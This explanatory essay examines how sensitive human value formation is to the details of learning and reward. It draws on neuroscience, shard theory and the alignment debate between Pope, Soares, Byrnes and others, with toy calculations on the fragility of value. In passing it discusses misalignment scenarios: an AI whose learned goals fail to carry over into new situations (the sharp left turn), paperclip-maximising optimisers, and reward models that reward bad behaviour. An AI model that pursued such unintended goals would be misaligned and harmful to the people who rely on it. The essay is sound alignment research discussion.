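# How sensitive human values are to the details of learning, and what this implies for training AI

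## How people are thought to acquire values

Value formation is the process by which a person, or an AI system, comes to care about some things and not others. A newborn reacts strongly to a few things, such as pain, sweetness and being held, but cannot recognise most of what the same person will care about at forty, such as a marriage, a reputation or the treatment of animals. Psychologists and neuroscientists have long studied how this change happens. AI safety researchers have recently begun to study it too, because developers also make AI systems by running a learning process on experience and reward, and nobody is sure how precisely they must set that process for the system to end up caring about the right things. Humans are the obvious case to study, since most of them come to care about other people. The question is how much their values would change if the details of their learning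 changed.

### A child who loves dogs

A value is a lasting tendency to favour some outcomes over others. For example, a woman of thirty who loves dogs turns down a flat because the landlord forbids pets. Her love of dogs is a value because it shapes her plans even when no dog is present. It may have started at the age of two with her pleasure in the warm fur of a neighbour's dog, but that pleasure was not yet a value.

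A reward is a signal inside the learner that something good has happened. When a toddler strokes a dog, the softness and warmth set off such a signal in her brain. Reinforcement learning is learning from these signals. Whatever the learner was doing or thinking shortly before a reward becomes more likely in similar circumstances, so the next day the toddler heads for the dog again. Punishing signals make it less likely, so if the dog had nipped her hand, she would have hung back.

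Predictive learning needs no reward. The brain keeps predicting what it will sense next and corrects itself when it is wrong. David Udell (2022), in *Shard Theory*, gives the example of guessing what lies at the edge of one's vision before turning to look. The girl learns this way that barking goes with a certain shape and that a wagging tail usually means no bite. Eventually she has a concept, "dog", that covers a dachshund, a wolfhound and a drawing in a picture book. Udell argues that a learner in a complicated world needs predictive learning as well as learning from reward, because rewards come too rarely to teach it everything.

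Reward circuitry is the inborn brain machinery that produces the signals that strengthen or weaken behaviour and thought. The environment is everything in the world around the learner, such as the neighbour's dog, the parents' laughter when the child pats it, and the country's custom of keeping dogs indoors.

Reward and value are easy to confuse, but much of the later argument depends on the difference. Udell points out that people know heroin would strongly activate their reward circuitry, and that most of them avoid it for that reason, because they can foresee what they would become and, given their present values, don't want that. Similarly, the woman of thirty wants her dog to be well, not the signal her brain produces when she strokes it, and she would refuse a pill that offered the signal in exchange for the dog.

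### From genes to values

Researchers in this debate generally describe this process at two levels. At the upper level, natural selection changes which genes are common over many generations. At the lower level, genes guide the growth of a brain with a certain learning process (its architecture and the rules by which it changes) and certain reward circuitry, and that brain then learns from one person's experience over a lifetime. Values appear only at the end of this chain. A person may come to care about the neighbour's dog, for example, even though no gene refers to that dog or to pet dogs in general.

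Evolution gave animals many intermediate rewards, for food and warmth, for play and exploration, and in humans for social bonding and imitation. Adam Marblestone explains in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* that a reward only for surviving and having children would arrive too late to teach the animal anything. What people come to love develops from the intermediate rewards, which is one reason so few people care about spreading their genes as such.

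Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety, gives the most detailed anatomical version of this picture. *Two subsystems*, a chapter of his series on brain-like AI (revised in January 2026), divides the brain into a learning part and a steering part. The learning part includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum, and makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain by volume. Its outputs are useless to the animal at first and improve with experience. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is inborn. It runs reflexes by itself and sends the learning part the rewards and other signals that direct its learning. In Byrnes's example, the cortexes of a human and a squirrel run broadly similar learning algorithms, but the human learns to seek status and the squirrel learns to bury nuts. He attributes most of this difference to the signals from the steering part.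 Similarly, a single AI learning algorithm can become good at chess under one reward and at Go under another.

Some of the evidence for this division comes from counting types of cells. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) reviews recent atlases of the whole mouse brain, which sort neurons by the genes active in them. The cortex and cerebellum hold the most neurons, but they largely repeat the same cell types. The greatest variety lies deep in the brain, in regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. We would expect this pattern if the learning part were general-purpose equipment that grows by copying, while the steering part were a long list of special-purpose circuits that selection had to add one at a time. Counting cell types can't establish what any of those circuits reward, but stimulation experiments offer better evidence. Researchers have produced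 thirst, itch, nausea and something like the distress of isolation in rodents by activating particular groups of cells in the steering part. Chen and Macosko also cite case reports of people who felt despair, shame or extreme generosity when doctors stimulated their midbrain or hypothalamus.

It is less clear how much of human kindness is already in the steering part. Chen and Macosko list compassion, social bonding and curiosity among the inborn drives. Byrnes also believes in inborn social drives, but his idea of a drive related to altruism is only some circuit that helps explain why people sometimes find helping others motivating. He doesn't expect such circuits to correspond neatly to the words people use for their motives. On that reading, the girl's concern for her sick dog could come partly from an inborn response to whimpering, without any circuit for concern about dogs.

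Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022, describes how rewards might turn into values as a person learns. According to the theory, a person's values are a collection of "shards", learned influences on decisions that become active in particular contexts. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a short summary from the research centre where Turner then worked, illustrates this with friendship, but a fondness for dogs could develop in the same way. When a toddler strokes a dog, the softness triggers a reward, and her brain strengthens whatever computations were active just before, such as "furry shape ahead, so reach out". Some irrelevant twitches are strengthened too, but they fade because they do not lead to further rewards. The useful computations link up with others, such as those for fetching the lead or pestering a parent for a walk, and draw on her improving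 concept of a dog. Years later, she has a dog-shard that influences her decisions whenever dogs are relevant, and that competes or bargains with shards concerned with money, sleep and friends.

As an account of habits, the theory is close to ordinary conditioning and hard to dispute. It is more speculative as an account of reflective values, which people defend in argument or revise after reading a book. Udell, who was working on the theory, conceded that it had no good explanation for how people get better over a lifetime at learning from old mistakes, and thought it would probably not succeed. It is useful here as a specific hypothesis that values come from fairly simple inborn rewards, a powerful learner, and a great deal of experience.

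### What genes can and cannot point to

*Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (Turner, 2022) gives a reason to expect the inborn rewards to be simple. It begins with a problem in AI. Suppose a developer wants a system to care about trees. After training, the system will probably have some internal concept of a tree, but before training nobody can tell which parts of the network will hold that concept, or in what form. The developer therefore can't write a program in advance that finds the concept and attaches a reward to it.

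Turner claims that genes face the same obstacle. People learn their concepts during life, probably in a cortex whose detailed connections start out random. Even the broad region that handles language varies from person to person, and the cells that encode a single idea vary even more. An inborn circuit has to connect to something at a predictable place, so the genome cannot specify a circuit that fires only when a person thinks about death, or family, or a rival's higher status. It can use signals whose place is fixed in advance, such as those from taste receptors or from the cells that carry signals out of the eye. Turner is willing to suppose that an inborn detector for cute faces takes its input from those eye cells and triggers a reward. Byrnes reasons similarly about mice, which flee from a dark shape expanding overhead. He argues that the detector for that shape must lie outside the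 visual cortex, because the cortex has to learn its patterns and no gene could specify which neurons will end up storing this one.

The girl's genes could therefore have supplied a reward for soft warmth, and perhaps for a puppy's big eyes, but not for her dog being happy.

Turner's thesis concerns only direct detection. Turner accepts that genes help to produce the entire adult brain, including all its concepts, much as a developer's code and data produce everything in a trained network. The thesis also allows for genetic differences that make one person more anxious or more affectionate than another.

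Turner argued that at least one of three things must be true: the genome has overcome the obstacle in people and it can also be overcome in AI; the genome has a solution that AI developers cannot copy; or the genome cannot directly address the great majority of interesting thoughts and concepts, and human values come about some other way. He argued for the third, partly because of how the brain reorganises itself in people blind from birth. He first put the chance that the genome can directly access several interesting mental events at no more than 4 per cent, then at 8 per cent after a conversation with the researcher Richard Ngo, and later at 3 per cent. These figures are considered guesses with no calculation behind them. If evolution had only crude rewards and learning to work with, and people still reliably come to love their families, then AI developers might make a lot of progress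 in instilling values without being able to read a network's concepts.

Jan Kulveit, another AI alignment researcher, thought the argument had led many people astray. In a reply to Turner's post, Kulveit pointed out that animals had elaborate systems for controlling their bodies long before they had a cortex. When the newer brain areas evolved, they received input from those older systems through interoception, the sense of internal states such as hunger, heartbeat, tension and the chemical changes that come with fear. The cortex learns partly by predicting these signals, so its concepts are already tied to what the body treats as good or bad. For example, imagining a dangerous-looking man with a weapon is enough to trigger the old fight-or-flight response. Kulveit argued that the genome influences many beliefs that matter for survival in this way, without having to specify where the brain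 stores them.

Turner agreed that the post should have dealt with this, and reasonably asked how anyone knew that the access extended to abstract concepts. The example of the armed man shows that a learned thought can set off an ancient reaction, but ordinary association would produce that result even if no gene had singled out the thought. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as access. Kulveit's point still matters for the rest of the argument. If the body's old control systems supply a rich set of goals to which learned concepts attach, then "simple rewards plus learning" understates what evolution provides, and anyone trying to reproduce the result in a machine would have more to copy.

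Byrnes has proposed a mechanism that falls between the two positions. As Marblestone describes it, the learning part contains many circuits called Thought Assessors. Each one learns to predict a particular inborn reaction, such as crying, flinching or laughing, from what the person is thinking. Connections that improve the prediction persist, and the others weaken. After enough experience, just thinking of a dog under a car triggers the assessor for distress, and the steering part responds even though it contains no representation of a dog or a car.

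No one has confirmed the details in people, and Marblestone expects the testing to take years. Songbirds offer some support for the general idea. A young bird memorises an older bird's song, and its dopamine neurons then signal whether each note it sings comes closer to the memorised one. This reward signal clearly depends on something the bird has learned, but a song is a pattern of sound, which is far less abstract than a concept like "family" or "death".

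### What sensitivity means

Udell suggests treating the cortex as a learner that receives observations from the world and reinforcement from the circuits beneath it, and asking which values result as one varies those two inputs. Adding the learning process itself as a third input gives a compact way to state the question:

V = f(L, R, E)

Here V stands for the values a person ends up with, L for the learning process, R for the reward circuitry and E for the environment. The function f is simply the whole course of development, which nobody can write down. Sensitivity is the amount by which V changes when one input changes and the others stay as they were. For the reward circuitry, with R′ as the altered version:

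sensitivity to R = the distance between f(L, R, E) and f(L, R′, E)

The inputs are harder to separate than they look in the notation. Genes affect both L and R, so a single mutation may change both. R also changes over a lifetime. Chen and Macosko note that puberty, body fat and social dominance all shift the strength of an animal's drives, so R has to include the rules by which the circuitry changes. R also affects experience, since a child who gets little pleasure from touch will approach fewer dogs and so have different experiences on the same street. It is simplest to let E mean the surroundings available to the child, and to count R's effects on experience as part of the sensitivity to R. Chance also affects development, so strictly f gives a range of likely outcomes.

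Interpreting a result about sensitivity requires knowing what kind of change produced it. Suppose the reward circuitry adds up several components, such as touch, sweetness, faces and company, each with its own strength. If the reward for touch were a tenth weaker, the toddler would still enjoy the dog and go back to it, but if it were five times weaker, she might prefer her blocks. Values can be stable under small changes but not under large ones, so a finding about small changes does not carry over to large ones.

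Removing a component altogether can matter more than weakening it. With no reward for touch, stroking a dog for the first time teaches her nothing. She may still come to love dogs if another component, perhaps the reward for company, can take its place. Otherwise she may never do so, even if she would have with a weaker reward for touch. Replacing the whole set of rewards, as in Byrnes's comparison of human and squirrel, is a still more drastic change.

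The answer also depends on how one measures the distance between two people's values. A coarse measure compares the broad things they care about. A fine measure compares how they rank outcomes, for example by taking the share of all pairs of outcomes on which they disagree. Suppose the outcomes are that the woman's dog lives another year, a stray finds a home, her nephew wins a scholarship, and she gets a promotion. With slightly different reward circuitry, she might have ranked the promotion above the stray but every other pair the same way. The coarse distance between the two versions of her is zero, since both love dogs and care about their families, while the fine distance is one sixth, since they disagree on one of the six possible pairs.

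Two people can look at the same evidence and disagree about whether human values are sensitive to the details of learning, because one has in mind "cares about other people" and the other "ranks outcomes as I do". The finer measure, which compares rankings, can also mislead readers who ignore the stakes, because it gives a swap between two trivial outcomes the same weight as a swap between a promotion and a nephew's life.

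## The argument that low sensitivity makes alignment easier

In July 2022 Nate Soares, then the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published an essay arguing that most plans for AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people want them to) avoided the hard part. He expected highly capable systems to take a "sharp left turn", in which their abilities would quickly extend to many new situations but the good behaviour they had learned in training would not. For example, developers might train a system to make diamonds and then find that it pursued something else. He cited human evolution as a precedent. Natural selection favoured people who spread their genes, but their descendants became intelligent enough to invent birth control.

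Quintin Pope replied beneath the essay that this was the wrong precedent. Evolution had shaped people's values only indirectly, through the learning process and the reward circuitry. In the notation V = f(L, R, E), once we know L, R and E for a particular woman, the story of how evolution arrived at her brain adds nothing to what we can predict about her values. Statisticians say that L, R and E "screen off" evolution:

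P(V | L, R, E, evolution) = P(V | L, R, E)

Pope concluded that humans provide two bodies of evidence about how training shapes values. The first is how evolution's criterion, the spread of genes, relates to what humans ended up wanting. The second is how one person's rewards and experiences relate to what that person ended up wanting. He thought that training an AI was much more like the second. In his own thinking, he gave the second about 66 per cent of the weight, evolution 4 per cent, and everything else 30 per cent.

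The equation is correct, but it applies only when we already know L and R. Nobody knows them in detail, so the history of selection is still evidence about what they contain. An AI designer also wants to know what a different L and R would have produced. To work that out from human cases, it helps to know whether the human settings are ordinary ones that almost any search would find, or rare ones that selection took a very long time to reach.

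### Why Pope set evolution aside

In August 2022 Pope expanded the comment into an essay with five reasons for preferring evidence from human learning. He now gave 60 per cent of the weight to human learning, 4 per cent to evolution and 36 per cent to other sources, including economics, microbial ecology, politics, game theory and experiments in machine learning. These were rough estimates of how much each source influenced his intuitions, and he called them "not very deeply considered".

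Pope began with the similarity between AI training and human evolution, which Steven Byrnes had already discussed in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. When engineers train an AI to play Pac-Man, an outer algorithm, the learning rule, keeps editing an inner algorithm, which plays the game. Human evolution also had an outer and an inner algorithm, but the inner one was a brain that did a lot of learning itself. Pope argued that AI training has one layer fewer. Gradient descent adjusts a network's numerical weights a little at a time to reduce its errors. This changes the AI's thinking directly, much as learning changes a person's, whereas natural selection could change only genes. The genome also has far fewer adjustable parts than a brain, or even than the networks of 2022, and the number of adjustable parts strongly affects how a system learns.

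Three of his reasons concern the amount and quality of the evidence. There are billions of people, each with a slightly different learning process, reward circuitry and upbringing, whereas the human species evolved once. Those people also cover a wider range of cases than a single evolutionary history does. Finally, researchers can watch people learn and run experiments today, but they largely have to guess what pressures our ancestors faced.

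The last reason was that evolution could not have made our ancestors care about spreading their genes as such anyway. They had no concept of genes, so none of them could come to value this, and selection had no variation to act on. By contrast, every child soon forms concepts of lollipops and other people, which makes them easy to come to value. A developer who trains a system that already has a concept of the intended goal is in a much better position than evolution was.

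This last reason considerably weakens the birth-control example. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* adds that evolution has no goals, so anyone who compares it with a training objective has to supply the goal themselves. Pope also extended his case from values to abilities. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, he argued that the human leap in ability happened for reasons peculiar to evolution. Natural selection does not pass on what one generation has learned, so each new brain has to start again.

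All five reasons, however, only compare human learning with evolution. Human learning could be the better analogy in every respect and still be a poor guide to AI. Pope later added a note to the essay, saying that he had since learned more about deep learning and that the weight he gave to different kinds of evidence had moved "quite a lot" towards results from machine learning.

### The argument in steps

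The claim about sensitivity came up in reply to a commenter called Signer, who had objected that people's reward circuitry and brain architecture hardly change from one person to the next. Pope answered with people born blind. They lack whatever inborn rewards depend on sight, and their brains put the visual cortex to other uses, yet they grow up with ordinary human values. He concluded that value formation can't be all that sensitive to "delicate parameters" of learning or reward. With the steps he left unstated, the argument runs as follows:

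1. Human values survive some large disturbances to the learning process and the reward circuitry.
2. Evolution could not have prepared a repair for those disturbances.
3. So the formation of human values does not depend on delicate settings.
4. AI training resembles human learning in the ways that matter for values.
5. So AI designers have a wide margin for error.

Lucius Bushnaq, another alignment researcher, made a similar claim in a comment on the same essay. He imagined a research programme that would measure how information flows through a network, work out how the network represents goals, and then prove which goals a given training objective selects for. He suspected that in simple systems these goals would be fairly predictable and would survive medium-sized changes to the objective or the architecture. He thought people seemed to fit this pattern, since it takes something like sociopathy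 or being "raised by wolves" to disrupt how they form values. He called the whole sketch a story that assumed his guesses about open questions were right.

Soares holds nearly the opposite view of where human kindness came from. *Human Values Are Contingent*, from the website for his and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls kindness a "glorious accident" that may have begun when our ancestors used their own brains as templates for predicting other people's.

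Pope's argument depends on the disturbances being large for the part of the brain that produces a given value, not just for the brain as a whole. If children come to care about others mainly through touch, voices and company, then removing sight leaves most of that machinery in place, so blindness is little evidence about what would happen if touch or company stopped being rewarding. One of Bushnaq's exceptions is someone raised by wolves, who has an ordinary brain and a drastically different environment. Sociopathy is a more awkward exception, because a person with it can reason, plan and hold a job while caring very little about anyone else. The process that forms values can therefore go badly wrong in at least one way without damaging competence. The rarity of sociopathy shows that human brains seldom end up this way, but a designer can't infer from it what fraction of all the other possible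 settings would.

Pope needs the claim about repairs to rule out a rival explanation, that human values are stable because selection added safeguards. Biologists call this kind of stability canalisation, the evolved tendency of development to reach the same result despite genetic or environmental disturbance. If this explanation is right, an AI without the safeguards might not be stable at all. Pope argues that blindness was so great a handicap for our ancestors that selection had little chance to adapt the value formation of blind people in particular.

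That is plausible for a repair specific to blindness, but one safeguard can protect against many problems. A child in the ancestral environment faced infections, hunger, head injuries and some harmful mutations. A brain with several overlapping routes to caring about its family would cope better with all of these, and it might then cope with blindness too, even if selection had never acted on blind people. Evolution can also prepare animals for emergencies. In a 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI alignment research, Pope described an experiment in which researchers sprayed very salty water into rats' mouths, and the rats learned to avoid the sprayer. When the researchers then injected the rats with a compound that imitates severe salt deprivation, the rats went straight to the sprayer, although nothing in their lives had taught them that salt could be good. Pope, following Byrnes,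 attributes this to a predictor much like a Thought Assessor, which had linked the sprayer with the taste of salt, and to an inborn rule that makes anything with that link attractive when the body is short of salt. Without such a rule, an animal would probably die before it learned by trial and error to seek salt.

The salt case concerns an appetite and a common danger, so it doesn't prove that anything similar protects kindness. But it does mean that the absence of a repair for blindness is only weak evidence that values have no evolved protection.

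Stable values could also have a source outside the brain. The openly speculative *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) treats values as mostly concepts that people learn through language, and that rewards only later connect to behaviour. A blind girl and her sighted brother hear the same stories, scoldings and gossip about who behaved badly. If their values come from these, then the values survive blindness because the children's environment stays the same. That would be a reason for optimism about training an AI on human writing, but it would be little evidence about how carefully designers must choose the rewards.

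### How little people differ

Signer's objection about reward circuitry is an example of what statisticians call range restriction. If cases differ only slightly in some feature, we can't learn from them what a large difference in that feature would do.

Suppose, for illustration, that the strength of the inborn reward for company runs from 0.8 to 1.2 times the average, and that nearly everyone in this range grows up caring about friends. A designer who tried to copy this reward might end up at 0.1, leave it out, or get the sign wrong so that company was unpleasant. The chance of learning to care about friends could stay the same at all lower strengths, or it could drop sharply at 0.5. Data from billions of people would let us measure that chance very precisely between 0.8 and 1.2, but not outside that range.

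Pope conceded much of this in August, accepting that human learning occupies a tiny region in the space of all possible minds and that this "greatly limits" what anyone can conclude about AI from people. He argued that the analogy with evolution has the same problem in a worse form, because there is only one human history to examine. That is a fair reply to someone who prefers the evolutionary analogy, but it doesn't support the inference that there is a wide margin for error. That inference requires evidence from humans to apply to the designs AI developers might actually use.

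In 2023 Pope objected more directly to Yudkowsky's picture of possible minds as a giant sphere with all of humanity in one tiny corner. He thought it misleading because data with very many dimensions almost always cluster along thin strands with vast gaps in between, and he expected the learning processes that can build powerful minds under real conditions to do the same. He cited research suggesting that one could train a network with about 30 million adjustable numbers by changing it in only 40 or fewer independent directions, although he acknowledged that ordinary training is much less confined. Without trying to copy the brain, AI developers had arrived at something like its combination of a lot of prediction and a little learning from reward, and they were training their systems mostly on human text. If all this is right, AI systems will end up closer to people than they would be in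 Yudkowsky's picture, and range restriction matters less.

This reply is weak because it mostly concerns what makes a mind powerful. Learning processes that don't work get thrown away, so the ones that do may well resemble each other. Rewards aren't selected in this way. Byrnes makes his point about chess and Go more starkly with AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. It becomes superhumanly good at winning at Go, and reversing only its reward would make it superhumanly good at losing. Byrnes thinks people's inborn rewards are critical to their kindness, and nobody yet knows what those rewards are.

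### A little more reward for dogs

Signer also denied that one can predict values across different reward functions. In both versions of his argument, Pope had relied on the example of someone who grew up with dogs and was fond of them, and who therefore probably doesn't want a future without dogs, or one in which dogs suffer greatly. Signer replied that the example works only because evolution had already put compassion into the reward circuitry, in a form that operates in any environment.

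A man who has happily spent every Saturday at the greyhound track has also had plenty of reward from dogs, and he wants a future with fast greyhounds in it. Whether he cares what happens to them after they stop winning depends on something other than how much he has enjoyed dogs. So the claim that people come to value what they found rewarding doesn't by itself predict the dog owner's concern for dogs' welfare.

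Pope made two replies. First, slightly strengthening the circuits that reward a person for being with dogs produces a person who likes dogs slightly more. He was claiming that small changes in reward make small changes in values, with no sudden jump to an alien obsession. Second, reward circuitry can't implement compassion directly and can only reward behaviour that compassion probably caused. He drew on the idea behind *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, Turner's argument that genes can't build a detector for a learned concept. Pope reasoned that the problem can't be extremely hard, since such a crude method works in humans.

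His second reply answers Signer if Turner is right about the genome, which Jan Kulveit disputed. But even if human rewards are crude, they could still be one of the few sets that lead to compassion. To know whether designers have much freedom, we would need to know how many other sets of crude rewards also lead to compassion, and humans have only ever grown up with versions of one set.

The claim that values respond smoothly to changes in reward is believable for small changes, but Signer had asked about "different reward functions", and Pope answered with a slightly stronger version of the same one. In an earlier discussion, Turner considered a larger change. He imagined a version of yourself who had grown up with the inborn rewards for scuttling spiders and small fluffy animals swapped. He expected the two of you to get along mostly fine, with rabbits in one part of the galaxy and spiders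 in another. In his example, values change a great deal, but only where the rewards changed. This is so far only a thought experiment, and it leaves open whether such an arrangement would be good enough.

Average outcomes can also change smoothly while individual outcomes change abruptly. Suppose a dog has nipped each of a thousand toddlers once. Those with a slightly stronger reward for soft fur are slightly more likely to try again, so strengthening that reward for all of them would gently raise their average fondness for dogs. But each child either goes back to the dog or doesn't, and only those who go back get years of further rewards. For a child near the tipping point, a tiny change in reward could decide whether she becomes a dog lover. Similarly, a company that trains one AI system and runs millions of copies of it depends on how that one system turns out, so a smooth average across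 all the systems it might have trained would offer little reassurance.

### Whether training an AI resembles growing up

Some good evidence supports the step from people to machines. According to Asterisk, neuroscientists found that some dopamine neurons respond very much like the reward-prediction errors in reinforcement learning, which measure the gap between the reward a learner expected and the one it got. On AXRP, Pope said he was comfortable describing human learning as driven mainly by the reduction of prediction errors and by reward signals. Language models similarly get most of their abilities from predicting text, and a little reinforcement learning then directs those abilities. Pope was pleased by a then-recent experiment in which researchers mixed human preferences into a model's training from the start. This seemed to him closer to how the brain learns, since its reward circuitry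 is already active in childhood.

He also named several influences on human values that fit neither prediction nor reward. Babies probably look at faces more than at other things, and so learn more about them. The distances between brain regions make some computations easier to learn than others. The amount of noise in the neurons may also affect which patterns a brain picks up, since it does in artificial networks. Anyone who claims that AI training resembles human learning "in the ways that matter" has to say whether these influences matter. Pope can reply that most of them don't if sensitivity is low. But then the claim of resemblance depends on low sensitivity, so it can't also be independent evidence that low sensitivity applies to machines.

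Pope's preferred strategy was to copy the process by which humans acquire values as closely as possible. He compared it to reproducing an old painting. A photograph would match the colours better, but a second painter would also reproduce, at least partly, the texture of the brushstrokes and the smell of the paint, even if nobody had listed them as features to copy. This is a sensible way to deal with features of human values that we don't know about, but the value-forming process must still tolerate a rough copy, because AI developers will not reproduce human infancy.

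Researchers also disagree about which part of human evolution and learning corresponds to the developers' code. Pope compared training code to the genome, the network's weights to the connections between neurons, and training to one person's lifetime of learning. He used this comparison to explain the taste for ice cream. In his account, modern people are new learners in a new environment, rather than Stone Age people whose behaviour changed when their environment did. They ate ice cream, were rewarded, and came to want more. He concluded that developers should not reward an AI for bad actions.

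Byrnes, in the discussion under Soares's essay, observed that Soares and Yudkowsky seemed to have a different analogy in mind, in which gradient descent plays the part of evolution and the important learning happens inside the trained system. Between one update and the next, such a system might think, learn and plan for the equivalent of many years. Soares expected much of an AI's growing ability to come from this kind of learning, as human ability comes more from culture and textbooks than from genes. The developers' rewards would then shape the learner but leave much of its later learning up to the system itself. Pope's analogy is therefore most useful for a system whose important learning takes place under the developers' rewards, and becomes less useful as the system learns more on its own.

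### Margin for error and means of control

If the argument is right and values respond only weakly to the details of training, designers could make large mistakes without doing much harm, but they would also have to make large changes to improve a system's values much.

A simple calculation makes this clear. Let s be the sensitivity to some training detail, per unit of change in it. Let ε be the largest error in values that the designers could accept, and D the distance between the values the system would acquire by default and the values they intend. If the response is roughly a straight line, then:

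largest harmless mistake = ε / s

change needed to correct the default = D / s

Suppose a 1 per cent change in the strength of some reward shifts values by 0.1 units, the default values are 5 units off target, and the designers can accept an error of 1 unit. They can then be wrong about the reward by up to 10 per cent, and they need to change it by 50 per cent to hit the target exactly. With a tenth of the sensitivity, they can be wrong by 100 per cent, but the correction they need is 500 per cent. Lower sensitivity increases the acceptable error and the necessary correction by the same factor. It is therefore very helpful if the default values are already acceptable, because almost nothing the designers do by accident will spoil them, but it also makes bad default values harder to correct.

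We don't notice this difficulty in the human case because when we say that blind people end up with "ordinary human values", we are comparing them with other humans, and a human brain develops human values by default. We can't use that comparison to estimate D for a machine. Pope's reasons for thinking D is small must come from elsewhere, mainly the similarity between human and machine learning and the human text on which developers train their systems.

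Pope seems to accept that low sensitivity would also make it harder to train an AI toward an arbitrary goal. When Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked why researchers shouldn't look for a method of aligning an AI to whatever goal someone chose, Pope said he doubted that any such method existed. Elsewhere he wrote that he wouldn't want techniques that worked equally well for every goal, since they would make it easy to turn a language model into a fanatical paperclip maker. These views are consistent, but they mean that his optimism depends heavily on what values AI systems end up with when nobody steers them very hard.

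Soares's critics face the reverse problem, because high sensitivity also gives designers a powerful means of control. If a slight change in the rewards can ruin an AI's values, then some slight change can also repair them. To make that repair, designers must be able to tell what the system values and in which direction to change it. High sensitivity is dangerous mainly when they can't, and Soares expects that they won't be able to, because he thinks the tools for reading an AI's thoughts will fail just as its abilities start to grow rapidly.

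Sensitivity can differ between inputs, and Pope's own remarks suggest he thought it did. In another discussion, he said that people "vary wildly" in how much they care about one another and about weaker creatures, and he counted this as a reason for hope. Picking the kindest person out of a thousand, he noted, takes only about 10 bits of selection (log₂ 1000 ≈ 10), so whatever makes people kind can probably be strengthened much further. But if people vary that much, something in their genes, upbringing or luck strongly affects their values. This is compatible with low sensitivity only if values respond weakly to some inputs, such as the layout of the cortex or the presence of sight, and strongly to others, such as which experiences a child finds rewarding and how other people treat her.

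The low-sensitivity argument is most useful if values respond weakly to what designers get wrong by accident and strongly to what they adjust on purpose. But designers can make accidental errors in the same input they adjust on purpose. Pope acknowledged that avoiding rewards for bad behaviour is not easy, partly because developers often train one model to supply the rewards for another, and don't know exactly what it rewards. This reward model is one of their main tools for shaping an AI's values, and its hidden errors affect the AI through the same rewards as their deliberate choices.

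## Whether small differences in values matter

The largest harmless mistake in training is ε / s, where s is the sensitivity and ε is the largest error in values that designers can accept. Pope's premises are about s. If he is right, a rough copy of human learning will produce roughly human values, but that helps designers very little if ε is close to zero. The size of ε depends partly on how powerful the system is. If a chatbot cares slightly less about novelty than its users do, the worst result is that they find it slightly dull. But the dispute is about AI systems that could reshape the world as they liked and that nobody could stop.

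### A future without boredom

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the minds that shape it have inherited human morals reliably and in detail. He did not object to a galaxy full of strange beings with pleasures he couldn't understand, but he thought it would come about only if something that valued such a galaxy worked to create it.

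Yudkowsky imagined several minds with almost all human values. One lacks only boredom, so it works out the best possible experience and replays it forever. Another wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real. It feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend, without doing either. An agent that cared about everything except conscious experience might make real discoveries with no one there to enjoy them, although he wasn't sure that this was possible.

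Yudkowsky argued that an intelligent mind need not get bored, because an efficient agent explores only while exploring is useful and then repeats the best option it has found. People want a steady supply of novelty for its own sake because evolution happened to make them that way.

He thought that more than one kind of loss would be fatal, but not every kind. *In Praise of Boredom*, from the same month, names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the most important human qualities. It argues that losing any one of them would remove most of the future's expected value, but that an alien species that had evolved just these few might be worth befriending. This standard is much less demanding than inheriting human morals in detail. One commenter on *Value is Fragile* guessed that evolved aliens would be very likely to feel something like pleasure and pain, moderately likely to get bored as people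 do, and unlikely to have a sense of humour. The commenter gave lower odds of pleasure, pain and boredom for an AI that maximised paperclips.

In all of Yudkowsky's examples, a value is missing altogether, so they don't show what would happen if a mind had every human value but in slightly wrong proportions.

### Wrong weights and missing parts

A small calculation, with numbers invented purely for illustration, separates the two kinds of error. Suppose that only friendship and discovery matter, with true weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and that they share one unit of resources. A share x goes to friendship and the rest to discovery. The true value of the result could depend on the shares in at least three ways:

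linear: V = 0.6x + 0.4(1 − x)

square root: V = 0.6√x + 0.4√(1 − x)

multiplied: V = x^0.6 × (1 − x)^0.4

The square root gives diminishing returns, so each extra bit of friendship adds less to the score than the one before. An optimiser divides the resources to maximise the score under its own values, and we then score the result under the true values.

| How value depends on the shares | Correct weights | Weights swapped | Friendship omitted |
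|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Square root | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Multiplied | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0 |

With linear value, the optimiser spends everything on whichever good it weights more heavily. If its weights are swapped, it spends everything on discovery, just as it would if it gave friendship no weight. With diminishing returns, the best plan gives friendship 69 per cent of the resources, and the swapped weights give it 31 per cent, which loses only about 8 per cent of the value. Swapping the weights also loses about 8 per cent when the values multiply, but leaving out friendship in that case loses all the value.

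We must therefore judge components with the wrong weight separately from missing components. When someone claims that a person's values survived a disturbance to learning mostly intact, we need to know whether every component remained but with a different strength, or whether one was missing, as concern for others may be in psychopathy.

An optimiser's objective can also include something extra. Suppose it has the correct weights for friendship and discovery but also gives paperclips a weight of 1. If value is linear in resources, the optimiser makes only paperclips and the true score is zero. If value grows with the square root of resources, it spends about two thirds of them on paperclips, and the true score is still 0.42.

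So it matters a great deal which of these forms is closest to the truth. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) suggests that the value of the future may be a product of many factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. A world of happy, free clones could then fall far short of the ideal because it lacks diversity. The paper's toy model draws each factor at random between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average factor is 0.5 but the average product is about 0.03, and only about one future in a thousand scores above 0.48.

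Moorhouse and MacAskill also doubt that diminishing returns offer much protection. If there is a limit to how good the universe can be, and it already contains vast numbers of alien civilisations, then humanity can add only a tiny amount to the total. Over such a small range, a curve is almost a straight line, so the linear case applies. This reasoning fails if the returns diminish within humanity's own future, but they find that view less plausible.

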